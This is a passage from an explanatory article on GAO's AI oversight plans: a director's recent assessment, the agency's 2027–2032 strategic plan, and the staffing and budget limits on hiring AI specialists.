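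The option on basic security practices has the strongest support from the incidents GAO described, since it would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. The National Academies also called for stronger security practices and better software across society. Improving basic security is less novel than certifying AI systems, and easier to start on.

### Her post and GAO's plans for AI

As of late 2026, Howard is still a director in STAA. The November assessment is her most recent known publication. GAO doesn't appear to publish a list of each director's current projects, so it is unclear what she is working on now.

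GAO released its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 on October 16, 2026. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that oversight of AI and other emerging technologies is a priority. GAO intends to assess how the government uses and oversees AI, including the risks, the effect on international competitiveness, and how well policies and regulations work. It will also examine AI's implications for national security, including hostile uses, autonomous systems, and the reliability of decisions made with AI.

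GAO plans to explain these issues to Congress partly through technology assessments, Howard's main line of work. Much of the rest of the plan sounds more like auditing. It also calls for faster hiring in data science, AI, cybersecurity and emerging technology, and for training existing staff to use AI.

That may be difficult while GAO is shrinking. Will reported that departures had badly affected its internal information technology unit. Franks said in March that the unit was still modernizing its systems but had to set priorities more carefully because resources were tight. In its April budget testimony, GAO named emerging science and technology as one of five priorities and requested 5.9% more in appropriations for fiscal 2027 than it received for 2026. Even with that increase, it expected to have 4.2% fewer staff. GAO could still hire more AI specialists, but it would then have to make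 larger cuts elsewhere in the agency.

The plan could also change under a permanent comptroller general, since GAO issued it under an acting one. A permanent appointee serves for 15 years, long enough to set different priorities.
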